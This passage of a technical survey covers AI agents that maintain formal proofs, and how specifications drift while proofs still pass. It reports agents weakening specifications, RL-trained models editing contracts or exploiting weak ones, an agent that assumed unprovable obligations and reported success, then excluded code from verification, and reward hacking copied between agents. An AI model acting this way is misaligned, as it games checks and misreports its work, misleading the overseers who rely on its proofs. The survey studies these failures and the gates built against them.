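The theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. However, small code changes can break the proof. If a programmer adds one line of C, the compiler may move other functions to new addresses, and proofs that use the old addresses will fail even though nobody edited those functions. Few people would want to repair such proofs after every compilation.

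The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and changed 2,822 lines of specifications and proofs, not counting generated files. The shortest update took two minutes and the longest took 12.2 hours, because the C code had gained a new check that changed a specification as well as most of the addresses. The researchers could measure 25 of the updates, which took 39.5 hours in total, or 1.8% of all the agents' working time. The longest update accounts for almost a third of those hours. Agents also wrote scripts that substitute new addresses automatically, to make later updates faster.

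This is the best evidence so far that agents can keep a large proof current through repeated changes. Most of the changes were small, though, and much of the repair was mechanical. Agents were also still writing the proof when the updates happened, so the early updates probably required less repair.

The researchers ran up to eight agent sessions at once, each with its own copy of the project. They gave every kernel function four files:

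- its specification;
- its machine instructions;
- the proof that the instructions meet the specification;
- a file that connects this proof to the proofs of the functions it calls.

With this layout, agents working on different functions rarely edit the same file, and Rocq can check the functions' proofs in parallel. The layout also makes clear which files an agent should leave alone. When everything about a function was in one file, agents sometimes changed the specification to make the proof easier.

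Checking time still limited progress. A build took 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, so a merge gate that ran a full build for every change could handle only 17 changes a day. Changing existing specifications was the slowest work. The researchers often had to strengthen what a system call guarantees, which affected many other files. Each attempt took about an hour and usually revealed one more problem.

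They saved some of these attempts by having agents review a plan before any agent wrote the full proof. In one case an agent had spent two days revising its design for the part of the kernel that keeps disk data in memory. Two other agents then reviewed the design, and the three passed it back and forth about ten times in a few hours. After that, the first agent finished the proof in about two hours.

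Another agent later translated the whole development from Rocq into Lean. The Lean version is about half as long and checks five times as fast. At that speed a full build would take about 16 minutes, and the gate could handle almost 90 changes a day.

Several of the researchers' observations are discouraging for maintenance. Agents needed little supervision to write new specifications and proofs, but even a fairly simple reorganisation of existing ones took careful prompting, and agents tended to fall back on the old design. When the researchers asked for a change that affected every specification, such as recording which processor is running the code, the agent kept rewriting files without finishing. They had to discard its work and start again with a more precise goal, and three problems took three attempts each.

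Agents were also poor at choosing abstractions. They first specified the file system in terms of data blocks on the disk, which gave very long specifications that broke easily. When the researchers made them describe files and directories instead, the specifications were shorter, small changes affected them less, and the agents could finish the proofs. The size of a proof tends to grow with the square of the size of its statement, so a person may save an agent more work by supplying a good abstraction than by writing a better prompt.

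### When contract changes need approval

In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues gave their agents much less freedom. They verified part of liblzma, a widely used compression library written in C. People wrote the contracts and the formal model of what the code should do, and agents wrote the proofs.

An agent may edit only the proof file assigned to it and may not change a definition, theorem or contract. If it concludes that a goal is impossible to prove as stated, it stops and writes a report that gives the exact change it proposes, explains why the change is unavoidable and argues that the C code behaves that way. A person then accepts or rejects the proposal. If the person accepts it, a coordinating agent applies it to a separate copy of the project, rebuilds the proofs, assigns agents to the ones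 that broke and requests a merge.

One such report concerned a loop that reads data in chunks, some compressed and some not. The loop's invariant allowed a state in which the program was halfway through preparing to decompress a chunk but about to copy an uncompressed one. The program never reaches this state, but the agent could not prove that from the invariant. It pointed out that only the code for compressed chunks begins the preparation, and proposed a stronger invariant that excludes this state. A reviewer approved it, and agents then proved that it holds at nine places in the code. Similarly, the second invariant in the safe version of edit A excludes paths that the loop never builds.

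The xv6 researchers let agents change even the contracts of kernel functions. Their policy and liblzma's can both be right, because the two projects prove different kinds of theorems. In xv6, conflicting contracts would make the proof of the top-level theorem fail. For liblzma, Shlyakhtun and colleagues proved a separate theorem about each function, and there is no overall theorem to reveal a contract that is too weak. The contracts are themselves the result, so somebody has to read them. Loop invariants are internal to the proof, and a bad one makes the proof fail without weakening the contract. A project with too few reviewers could therefore safely let agents change invariants and ask people to approve only contracts and definitions.

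The proofs would be hard to maintain in their present form. The main decoding function has 338 lines of C, and its proof has 183,268. The proof is so long partly because the function uses a macro, a piece of text that the compiler copies into the code wherever the macro's name appears. This macro saves the decoder's state and returns. The compiler makes 32 copies of it, and each copy needs its own proof that the function meets its contract. Agents also repeated themselves. About 42% of the lines in the main pieces of the proof are in blocks that appear word for word in several pieces, and agents wrote out one argument about the decoder's state 63 times. If somebody changes the definition behind that argument, agents may have to fix all 63 copies.

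Checking a single file from the beginning can take hours and up to 20 gigabytes of memory. The team therefore built a tool that keeps the checked part of a file in memory and rechecks only what follows an edit. It also lets an agent cut one goal out of a proof and work on it in a separate file while other agents work on the rest. After finishing the proofs, agents searched the project for slow steps, and most of the files they worked on became at least 30% faster to check.

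The liblzma project shows how agents can respond to a changed specification. Its C code hardly changed after the team adapted it to the proof tool, so the project provides no evidence of how a new release of the library would affect these proofs.

### Repairing a verified compiler

*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) describes agents that change verified code and its proof in the same session. The repair system, ACDC, works on Axon, a compiler that an agent had written and verified in Lean under human supervision.

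A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and often rewrites the program to make it faster. In Axon, each rewrite comes with a certificate, a detailed argument that the new program behaves like the old one. Axon discards the rewrite if a certificate checker finds a fault in the argument. The parts of Axon that do the rewriting are unverified, but the checker has a proof in Lean that it never accepts a rewrite that changes a program's behaviour. Axon thus performs a small regression verification every time it rewrites a program.

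ACDC generates random programs and collects the cases where the checker rejects a certificate or an unverified part of the compiler gives a wrong result. Claude Opus 4.8 then repairs the causes one by one and validates each repair on new random programs.

In one case the checker was too strict about division. A division can fail only if the divisor is zero, but the checker also required the number being divided to correspond to a variable in the original program. It therefore rejected a correct rewrite that had moved a constant out of a loop. The agent relaxed the rule so that the number could also be a known constant. It added 7 lines to the checker and removed 2, then updated the proof by adding 29 lines and removing 13. If the agent had relaxed the rule too far, it could not have completed the proof.

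The agents made 23 repairs and eliminated every problem that the tests had found. Nine of the repairs changed both code and proof.

| Kind of repair | Number | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and proof | 9 | 45 minutes | $8.73 |
| Code only | 14 | 14 minutes | $2.98 |

The code-only row includes one repair that changed two lines in files that contain proofs. Costs are at list prices and exclude failed attempts. In the largest repair, the checker grew by 31 lines and its proof by 196. That repair took 79 minutes and cost $43.54.

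Fourteen of the repairs, including eight to the checker and its proof, formed a single chain in which each agent started from the previous agent's code. Agents wrote every line of the proof, and it held throughout the chain. However, the theorem about the checker never changed, and none of the repairs gave users a new feature. Axon also compiles only a small language. An agent could sometimes avoid a difficult proof by giving something up. In one repair, it made the compiler abandon a correct rewrite because extending the checker to accept it would have taken too much work. Rinard considers this a reasonable engineering decision, and it was safe, but a product team might want to make such decisions itself.

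### Experience reports and controlled trials

Each of these projects reports its effort differently.

| Project | Changes covered | Human effort | Agent time and cost | Time to check the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type system in Lean | 48 repairs and 35 changes to definitions and proofs | help with 16% of tasks | not reported | not reported |
| CertiGC | one large change to the C code | 415 prompts | 59 hours; cost not reported | not reported |
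| xv6 | 26 kernel versions | 6,058 prompts, including 157 for 25 of the updates | 2,153 hours; under $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented computers | 81 minutes |
| liblzma | changes to specifications, with the C code nearly fixed | not reported | 1,595 sessions over 70 days for the main function; cost not reported | hours for the largest files |
| ACDC | 23 repairs | not reported | 11.5 hours and $171 for successful repairs | not reported |

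The number of prompts leaves out most of the human work. For xv6, the two researchers also designed the overall proof and worked out the main abstractions, and their prompts contain about 160,000 words. The low subscription cost also doesn't show what a company would pay for the same amount of computing.

All five are accounts by people who chose the project, ran it and wrote about it when it succeeded. They are good evidence that agents can do the work, but we can't infer much from them about how often agents would succeed elsewhere. Nobody had a second team do the same updates without agents, or gave the same updates to several agents to see how much the results varied. The controlled comparisons in ProofCoder and Vero don't have these weaknesses, but their agents never had to update anything.

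Lwin's controlled trials on maintenance are the most relevant. They used VeriPy, the tool that compares versions of Python functions. Lwin tested access to the old proof and information about the available library as separate factors.

An agent that reads an old proof learns which lemmas exist as well as how the argument goes. For example, the old proof of `resolve` might use a library lemma about adding a component to a path. Another agent might do equally well with just a list of the available lemmas, so a trial must vary the proof and the list separately to show which one helped. If an old proof raises an agent's success rate from 40% to 60%, a trial would need roughly 100 cases with the proof and 100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

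An old proof might even be a disadvantage after some edits. It probably helps when most of its argument still applies, as in the repairs that Xu and Odersky recorded. But the agents working on xv6 kept returning to old designs, and in CertiGC, an invariant used throughout the development had to be abandoned. An agent that starts from the old proof may spend hours trying to save the part it needs to remove.

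## Specification drift: when the proof passes but the statement has changed

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, apart from rare bugs like the one in Lean's kernel in July 2026. But relying on it to preserve a safety property assumes that the statement stays the same between attempts. An agent with a failing proof can either fix the proof or change the statement until the proof succeeds, and the checker accepts both.

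Kleppmann expects the hard part to become writing the right specification, which he considers far easier than writing a proof by hand. That may be true of writing a specification once, but when agents continuously edit the code, the specification also has to stay right. *Pre-QED* (2026) argues that as agents make proofs easy to produce, the main risk becomes the gap between what a proof establishes and what it appears to guarantee.

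Specification drift is a series of accepted edits that changes what is proved without anyone deciding to change it. Edit C is one step in such a series. It turned `Inside` into a text-prefix test, which made `/database/x` count as inside `/data`, although nobody had decided that it should.

### Sixteen changes in a water-tank controller

The best-documented case of drift is a project that its own developers audited, as Woodcock, Leite and colleagues describe in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026). The project verifies a controller for two water tanks. A pump fills the upper tank, which drains into the lower one, and the controller sets the pump at regular intervals to keep the lower tank near a target level. It has four requirements:

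- safety: neither tank overflows;
- settling: after the target changes, the level gets close to it within a fixed time;
- tracking: the level stays close while the target stays the same;
- availability: the system behaves acceptably for enough of the time.

The project began as nine Isabelle files with ten unfinished proofs. The researchers asked ChatGPT for proofs, checked them in Isabelle and used the errors to guide the next attempt. They went through 59 versions, of which 36 were broken. The finished project had 16 files and about 6,250 lines, and Isabelle accepted all of it. It contained no `sorry`, `oops` or added axioms, which are the usual signs of an incomplete proof.

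The researchers then compared it with the original outline. Of the 100 definitions and theorems in the outline, 16 had changed.

| What changed | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders received a definition | 4 | necessary, but each definition fixes one interpretation |
| Assumptions about the tanks and the flow | 4 | a sounder argument that covers fewer systems |
| The safety limit | 6 | a tank filled exactly to capacity now counts as safe |
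| The final theorem and its public version | 2 | three requirements became assumptions |

The last row is the most serious. Simplified, the final theorem changed like this:

```
intended: if the controller runs the tanks,
          then safety, settling, tracking and availability hold

drifted:  if settling, tracking and availability hold,
          then safety, settling, tracking and availability hold
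```

Isabelle correctly accepted the second statement, but it establishes only safety. The project still exported it under a name that implied end-to-end assurance, so a reader would naturally have assumed that all four requirements were proved.

The safety limit changed by a single symbol, from < to ≤. The original rule left a margin for measurement errors, since a full tank already counted as unsafe. Under the new rule, the monitoring program reports a full tank as safe.

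This could happen without any agent acting in bad faith. Proofs often failed because of a real problem outside the proof, such as a missing definition or a statement that needed rewording, and each fix looked reasonable at the time. Several of the 16 changes were improvements. But at that stage nothing protected the statements, and nobody compared the whole with the original until the end.

The audit covers one project, and the researchers decided for themselves which changes mattered. A co-author re-examined the audit, but no outsider has. It shows that drift can affect the main theorem of a project written by experts, but not how often that happens.

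### Limiting what an edit may touch

The researchers repaired the project with CAPRI, their tool for controlling which parts of a file a model may change. Its rule is

accept the edit if Build and Conforms both hold.

Build means that Isabelle accepts the new version. Conforms means that the edit stays within a written permission, which CAPRI calls a contract, though it is unrelated to the contract of a function. For a proof repair, Conforms has three parts:

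1. every byte outside the permitted region is the same as before;
2. the theorem that the model had to prove still exists;
3. the new version contains no forbidden command, such as `sorry` or one that adds an axiom.

Woodcock and colleagues report that, in the earlier CAPRI experiment, one of the six repairs that changed protected text added the desired conclusion to the theorem's assumptions and then proved it in one step. The final theorem about the water tanks had drifted into much the same form over many versions. CAPRI catches both changes because it compares the files directly, regardless of whether the proof succeeded.

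For the water tanks, the researchers went back to the nine original files and used the larger version as a source of lemmas. They finished all ten proofs, each under its own permission. If a proof needed a change to a definition, they had to write a wider permission that named the files to be edited. The permission for the last step, for example, allowed edits to four files.

The new final theorem derives all four requirements from a precise description of how the tanks behave over time. Nobody has yet proved that the controller always produces this behaviour. The researchers recorded that proof as a separate numbered task, so the gap is now visible.

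CAPRI rejects even harmless reformatting outside the permitted region. More importantly, it can't detect harmful changes inside the region. If `Inside` is protected, CAPRI rejects edit C. But if someone had asked the agent to tidy up the path-handling definitions, `Inside` would be in the permitted region, and CAPRI would accept the edit. The checker that makes these comparisons is also unverified software.

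### Fingerprinting a statement with its definitions

A reviewer who approves the theorem about `resolve` also, in effect, approves the definition of `Inside`. Edit C should therefore cancel the approval, even though it leaves the theorem's text unchanged. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for Lean that does this.

ProofPatch doesn't compare source text. It compares elaborated terms, the form a statement has after Lean has expanded all notation and filled in everything the author left implicit. It computes a fingerprint F(d) for each theorem's statement and for each definition, then combines these into a second fingerprint that covers everything the statement depends on:

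R(d) = hash of F(d) together with R(u) for every u that d mentions.

Dafny's dependency checksums work similarly, but they determine which proofs to re-check. R(d) covers only what a person has to judge, and leaves out the proof because the kernel checks it.

When a reviewer approves a theorem, ProofPatch stores a receipt with both fingerprints. If R(d) later changes, the theorem goes back to the reviewer. A reviewer can also lock a statement or a definition, and then ProofPatch blocks any edit that changes it.

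Che and colleagues illustrate this with a function `clamp(lo, hi, x)`, which moves a number x into the range from `lo` to `hi`. An edit swaps the order of two operations in its body:

```
old: max(lo, min(hi, x))
new: min(hi, max(lo, x))
```

The two versions return the same result whenever `lo` is at most `hi`. Otherwise they can differ; for example, `clamp(5, 0, 7)` was 5 and is now 0. All the proofs in the file still pass. ProofPatch sends back the receipts for all five theorems that depend on `clamp`, including two that mention only `score`, a function that calls it. It also blocks the edit because the reviewer had locked the definition.

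Edit C would have the same result if the file-saving program were written in Lean. The fingerprint of `Inside` would change, so R would change for the theorem about `resolve`, and the approval would lapse. A lock on `Inside` would block the edit.

However, receipts are less convenient for programs than for mathematics. The theorem mentions `resolve` as well as `Inside`, so in Lean its fingerprint covers the code of `resolve` too. A person would have to review the theorem again after every edit to that code, including the harmless edit B. A lock on `Inside` avoids this because it is unaffected when `resolve` changes, but it covers only the definition itself. If `Inside` uses a function that splits paths at slashes, that function needs its own lock.

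Che and colleagues tested the receipts on 229 pairs of consecutive versions of files from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. They assumed that a reviewer had approved every theorem in each earlier version, 12,898 approvals in all, and counted how many would need another review in the later version.

| Method | Sent back | Sent back needlessly | Wrongly kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the text of each theorem | 94 | 54 | 78 |
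| Compare the text of each theorem, everything it names and the settings around it | 1,831 | 1,714 | 1 |
| Send back everything in a changed file | 12,898 | 12,780 | 0 |
| ProofPatch | 118 | 0 | 0 |

The last row contains zeros because Che and colleagues defined a real change by the same test that ProofPatch applies. A reviewer would still find some of the 118 unnecessary. In one commit, 26 theorems went back for review although they stated the same facts as before, because Lean could not verify that the old and new definitions agree without an actual proof. The more useful result is in the first row, where comparing the text of theorems, as a person reading a list of changes does, missed two-thirds of the cases in which the meaning may have changed.

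The test compared one file at a time and held the rest of the library fixed. In normal use, a new version of Lean or an edit to any project file that the theorem's file imports cancels every receipt in the theorem's file and makes its locks fail. Agents working on a program split over many files would trigger these failures constantly.

Che and colleagues also made 344 runs of an agent based on Qwen3.5-122B, with ProofPatch as the gate. In 200 of the runs, they first altered a theorem, usually making it false, then locked it and asked for a proof. In the first 100 of these, the agent gave up 78 times. The gate refused five of its files, one with the original statement restored and four with `sorry` still in place. After Che and colleagues told the agent not to give up, the gate refused eight more. No changed statement or `sorry` got through in any run. But the agent rarely attempted either,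 so the runs did not test the gate heavily, and a stronger model might try harder.

None of this shows whether the approved statement was right. ProofPatch helps a little by searching for counterexamples, checking whether the assumptions contradict each other, and testing whether the theorem still holds without each assumption. On 1,527 statements that people had judged, these checks were right in 88% to 96% of the cases they flagged, but found only 5% to 8% of the bad statements. Most of the bad statements they missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing. The text-prefix version of `Inside` is an example, since the definition alone doesn't show that `/database` is a different folder.

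### An assumption that nobody saw

A tool can also report a stronger statement than the one it proved. VeriPy lets people and agents supply extra lemmas in a separate file. In Lean, an author can declare an assumption once, and it applies to the theorems that follow. During an audit, Lwin found that the extra file could declare False as an assumption.

Anything follows from a false assumption. With such a file, the theorem about `resolve` would become

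if False, then for every name, Inside(root, resolve(root, name)).

This is true of any function. Lean would correctly accept it, and VeriPy would report that the function met its contract unconditionally. Lean's list of the axioms a proof uses wouldn't reveal the problem either, because an assumption of a theorem is not an axiom. Lwin changed VeriPy to reject such declarations and kept the attack as a permanent test.

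A gate must compare the complete statement that the kernel checked, with all its assumptions, against the intended statement. ProofPatch's fingerprints include these assumptions because they are part of the elaborated term.

### Whether agents weaken specifications

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often models take such shortcuts. The study used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, to teach models to write Dafny programs that a verifier accepts. The models were required to leave the specification unchanged, but before training they changed it in 10% to 45% of their submissions, depending on the size of the model.

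Ma and colleagues made this unprofitable. An audit compares the submitted specification with the original and looks for commands that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. The score then depends on both the verifier and the audit:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification intact | 0 to 1 |
| Specification changed, even if the program verifies | −1 to 0 |
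| Claim accepted without proof | −2 or less |

During training, the share of submissions that failed the audit fell to almost zero for the largest model (35 billion parameters). Models evidently learn to leave specifications alone when changing them is never rewarded. If a team's merge gate checks only proofs, agents may instead learn to weaken specifications, because doing so helps get their code merged.

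The audit ignores formatting and the order of clauses, so it is less strict than CAPRI. Ma and colleagues list contracts and data types among the things it compares, but not the bodies of definitions such as `Inside`. A merge gate that copied the audit would also have to compare those bodies to catch edit C.

A model can also exploit a weak specification without changing it. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a smaller model on Dafny tasks, and its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then read some of the programs. One task asked for a solution to a packing problem, but its contract required only that the result be at least 0, so the model wrote a program that returned 0. Another task's specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model's program called that function.

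Tan inspected the outputs for only five tasks, so nobody knows how much of the 58.1% came from such tricks. A second run used about half of a larger collection, keeping only tasks that another model had rated as faithful and not too easy. The reward in that run peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%, though some of the difference is because the tasks were also harder.

These experiments used fairly small models, and stronger agents may behave better or just find subtler shortcuts. In a team, one agent's shortcut can also spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Most models rarely cheated alone but usually did so after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Many copied a cheat even when the record showed it had been rejected, though Claude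 Opus 5.5 never copied one.

Vaid's tasks involved tests, not proofs, so weakened definitions might not spread in the same way. But a codebase is a record of accepted work that every agent reads. If edit C gets through, later agents will find a text-prefix check in the project's most trusted file and may reuse it elsewhere.

### Measuring how much a specification allows

Tan's packing task had a useless contract from the start, and comparing it with an earlier version would not have helped. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, measure a contract's strength directly. For an input x that meets the precondition, let

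A(x) = the set of outputs that the contract allows.

A contract is strong if A(x) contains exactly one output for every such x, and weak if it contains more than one for some x.

To show that a contract is weak, DafnyCert makes small changes to the program until it finds a version that still verifies but returns something different. For example, one method computes how many rungs somebody must add to a ladder, but its contract requires only that the result be at least 0. The method returns 462 for one ladder, but a version that always returns 0 also verifies. To show that a contract is strong, DafnyCert calls the method twice with the same input and has Dafny try to prove that the results are equal. Dafny uses only the method's contract for this proof, so the proof can succeed only if the contract allows only one result for each input.

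Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks and found that 3,323 of the contracts were weak. In one benchmark, a language model had written and labelled the contracts. Among files with a single method, 70.2% of the contracts it had labelled strong were weak. People had labelled the contracts in the other benchmark, and 19 of the 185 they had labelled strong (10.3%) were weak.

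Most safety properties are weak on purpose, so a weak contract isn't necessarily a bad one. The contract of `resolve` allows every path inside the root, so a version that always returned `/data` would also verify. DafnyCert would classify the contract as weak both before and after edit C. A strong contract can still be wrong if the only output it allows is one that nobody wanted.

The test for drift is whether A(x) has grown. Edit C added `/database/x` to a set that had contained only paths inside `/data`. A gate could detect this by keeping a collection of broken versions of the program, as Galois did for s2n, and checking that the verifier still rejects each one. DafnyCert's search could supply new candidates automatically. It took a median of 35 seconds to find a weakness, which is fast enough to run whenever a contract changes. Somebody would still have to separate the harmless alternatives,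 such as always returning `/data`, from the dangerous ones.

### When the specification has to change

Some edits should change the specification, because people's requirements change. Consider two requests for the file-saving program, whose top-level property is that every path it writes to is inside `/data`:

- each user may write only to their own folder, such as `/data/ann`;
- users may also save files in a new folder, `/shared`.

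The first edit makes the property stricter, and the second relaxes it. A rule for changing specifications should allow both and block edit C. The three obvious rules are to freeze the top-level statements, to have a person approve every change, and to require a proof that the new statement implies the old one.

| Proposed change | Frozen statements | Approval by a person | New must imply old |
|---|---|---|---|
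| Edit C: `Inside` becomes a text-prefix test | blocked | blocked if the reviewer notices | blocked |
| Each user keeps to their own folder | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| Users may also write to `/shared` | blocked | allowed | blocked |

**Freezing** is the fastest rule to enforce. Once ProofPatch has indexed both versions of a file, it compares them in about 10 milliseconds, far less than the time it takes to check a proof. The drawback is that no agent can do the work when a requirement changes. A rule like "never write outside `/data`" may change once a year, but seL4's requirements change with nearly every new feature.

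Some specifications should remain editable. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an agent that got stuck because it had written false specifications for some internal functions. In one case it had omitted the requirement that the inputs be in standard form, and a single pair of numbers disproved the statement. The project then let the agent correct its own internal specifications, but not the code, the public contracts or the trusted library. As with loop invariants, this is safe because an internal specification that is too weak makes the proof of the public contract fail.

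**Approval by a person** can handle any change, and the teams behind liblzma's proofs and CAPRI both rely on it, but it takes reviewers' time. In the Mathlib test, ProofPatch required 118 approvals over 229 edits, or about one for every two edits. At that rate, a gate that handles 144 edits a day would require about 74 approvals. If each takes five minutes, reviewers would spend just over six hours a day reading, which is close to a full-time job. The text comparison that missed only one change would require about 96 hours of reading a day, or the work of twelve people.

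These figures could be too high or too low. Mathlib is a mathematics library, and real reviewers wouldn't have approved every theorem in it. Nearly half of the 118 came from two commits, and someone who read each changed definition once could settle most of those together. But the figures leave out approvals that lapse when an imported file changes. Tired reviewers will also miss things, and the labels Silva and colleagues checked suggest that even careful readers overrate some specifications.

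Proofs that take little effort to produce can make the reviewer's job easier. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes a project in which an agent sometimes attempted a complete proof just to test a draft specification. The places where the proof failed showed which cases the draft had got wrong. An agent could test a proposed statement the same way before anyone reviews it.

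**Requiring the new statement to imply the old one** needs no person at all when it works. The gate keeps a copy of the old definition, say `Inside_old`, and asks for a proof that

for every path, if Inside_new(root, path), then Inside_old(root, path).

Edit C fails because `/database/x` satisfies the new definition but not the old one. The rule would also have stopped the worst changes to the water-tank project. A level that is at most the tank's capacity isn't necessarily strictly below it. Deriving the intended final theorem from the drifted one would have required proving settling, tracking and availability from the controller's behaviour, and those proofs were missing.

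The request to keep each user in their own folder passes easily, since every path inside `/data/ann` is also inside `/data`. The guarantee also holds across many edits, because if each version of the statement implies the one before it, the latest version implies the first.

The gate has to apply this rule to the whole program's property, not to each contract separately. The usual test for a single contract is whether the new version accepts every input the old one accepted and guarantees at least as much about the result. For example, `write_file` requires every caller to supply a path inside `/data`. If an agent deletes that requirement, the new contract accepts more inputs and guarantees just as much, so it passes, even though the requirement was the only thing that stopped `export` from writing anywhere on the disk.

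The gate must write the implication, because an agent that could edit `Inside_old` could make the proof trivial. If an edit changes how the program represents paths, the old and new statements are about different types of data, and somebody has to approve a translation between them. A failed proof doesn't show that the new statement is weaker, because a proof may exist that nobody has found. A stricter property also isn't always better. "The program never writes anything" implies the original property, so the rule would let an agent disable saving, and only tests or users would notice.

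The three rules work best together. The gate locks the top-level statements and every definition they use, so most edits need no further check. If an edit changes a locked definition, an agent may try to prove that the new statement implies the old one. Only changes that fail this step go to a person. If one edit in twenty touches a locked definition and half of those pass the implication check, then 144 edits a day leave three or four for review, few enough for one person to read carefully.

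The failed check can also give the reviewer a specific case to judge. For the second request, the gate would show that the new statement allows `/shared/notes.txt` and the old one didn't, which is the change the users asked for. For edit C, it would show `/database/x`.

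## Assumptions and unverified code around the proof

Locking `Inside` and every other definition in the theorem would not stop edit D, because `export` never calls `resolve`.

What users care about is that the program never writes outside `/data`. That requires four things to hold together:

- `resolve` returns only paths inside `/data`;
- every write uses a path that `resolve` returned;
- the running program behaves like the code in the proof;
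- the operating system writes to the folder that the path names.

The proof establishes only the claim about `resolve`. An edit can break any of the others while the proof still checks.

| What changes | Example in the file-saving program |
|---|---|
| Callers | `export` writes to disk without calling `resolve` |
| A dependency | a new version of the archive library puts temporary files in `/tmp` |
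| Compiler or build settings | a build option selects a faster, unverified version of `resolve` |
| Hardware or operating system | on a new server, `/data/ann` is a symbolic link to another folder |
| A separate model | the proof is about a Lean copy of `resolve`, and an agent edits only the version that runs |

### What escaped the proofs in agent-written security software

*The Prover Is the Judge* describes a collection of security programs written in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for verification. The collection has 77,700 lines of code, and SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, proved all 49,280 proof obligations, the individual conditions that the code must satisfy. Agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote everything except a 1,800-line hash map, which accounts for 5,039 of the obligations. A human supervisor gave them general direction but wrote none of their code,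 contracts or proofs. One encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable version.

The obligations differ greatly in what they establish. For a few components, such as the hash functions and the AES cipher, GNATprove showed that the code computes the right result. For FrodoKEM and the network protocols, it mostly showed only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array.

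Two serious mistakes got past these proofs. One was in the FrodoKEM routine that packs a message into a list of numbers. The agent's version always put two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest FrodoKEM size but wrong for the larger ones. This doesn't cause a run-time error, so GNATprove accepted the code.

The other mistake was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The standard derives each encryption key by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them:

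```
standard: hash(K, H, X, session_id)
agent:    hash(K, X, H, session_id)
```

The opening handshake succeeded because it doesn't use the derived keys. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. A test between two copies of the agent's program would have passed, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

The agents also avoided some proofs. When one couldn't prove certain obligations, it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. After the supervisor banned this, agents began marking code as outside the scope of verification.

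| Problem | Boundary it crossed | What caught it |
|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM packs the wrong number of bits | between the specification and the published standard | official test cases for the larger sizes |
| SSH hashes values in the wrong order | between the specification and the published standard | a connection to OpenSSH |
| Agent assumes facts it can't prove | between proved and assumed facts | human review |
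| Agent excludes code from verification | between verified and unverified code | human review |

The two coding mistakes were there from the start, so no later edit was needed to take the program outside what the proof covered. Excluding code from verification is closer to edit D, because the excluded code can run without any proof about it. A merge gate can't forbid all exclusions, since some code, such as that which opens network connections, can't be modelled in SPARK. It could instead keep a list of the excluded code and require approval whenever the list grows.

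Functional proofs also don't cover how long a program takes to run, and an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from that. The project used timing tests to look for such leaks, but tests can't rule them out.

### Where people have found bugs in verified programs

The same pattern appeared before agents wrote proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers, and found 16 bugs.

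| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that talks to the disk and network, and its runtime | 11 | the server erases its old snapshot before it has safely saved the new one, so a crash in between loses data |
| Specification | 2 | after a seven-line change, IronFleet may carry out a repeated request twice, and it still verifies |
| Verification tools | 3 | the build tool reports success after the solver crashes |

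They searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, the hardest part of such systems to get right. By contrast, users and developers of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. The unverified systems are larger and have far more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that proofs work well on the code they cover.

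One of the 11 bugs was in code generated from a verified function. The function called itself once for each request that another server had missed, and it ran out of memory for nested calls after about 500,000 missed requests. The proof assumed that this memory was unlimited.

When the solver crashed, Dafny still printed its usual summary with no errors and reported the crash in a separate message. The build tool stopped reading after the summary, so it would have accepted any program. A merge gate could have the same flaw. Fonseca and colleagues recommend also running the tools on a program that should fail. A gate could do this alongside every real check and stop accepting changes if the bad program passes.

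More recent cases come from cryptography. The library HACL\* has about 135,000 lines generated from verified code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Bhargavan (2026) reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the library's developers found errors in the specifications twice in nine years, while users more often found bugs in the connecting code. Bhargavan also describes a bug of his own in libcrux, a newer library. He had written a substitute for a special processor instruction, but his tests never ran it because the test machines had the instruction. Moving an unchanged program to an older processor could therefore expose a bug.

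In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs, one of them a wrong constant. Bhargavan had written in February that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi's list, last revised in June, shows that the specifications and proofs needed auditing too.

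Fuzzing lean-zip exposed a bug in Lean's runtime that shows how a dependency can undermine a proof. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. According to kirancodes.me, the runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read the whole file into them. The lean-zip proofs rested on the assumption that the runtime handles memory correctly, so they could not reveal this bug.

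### When the proof is about a model

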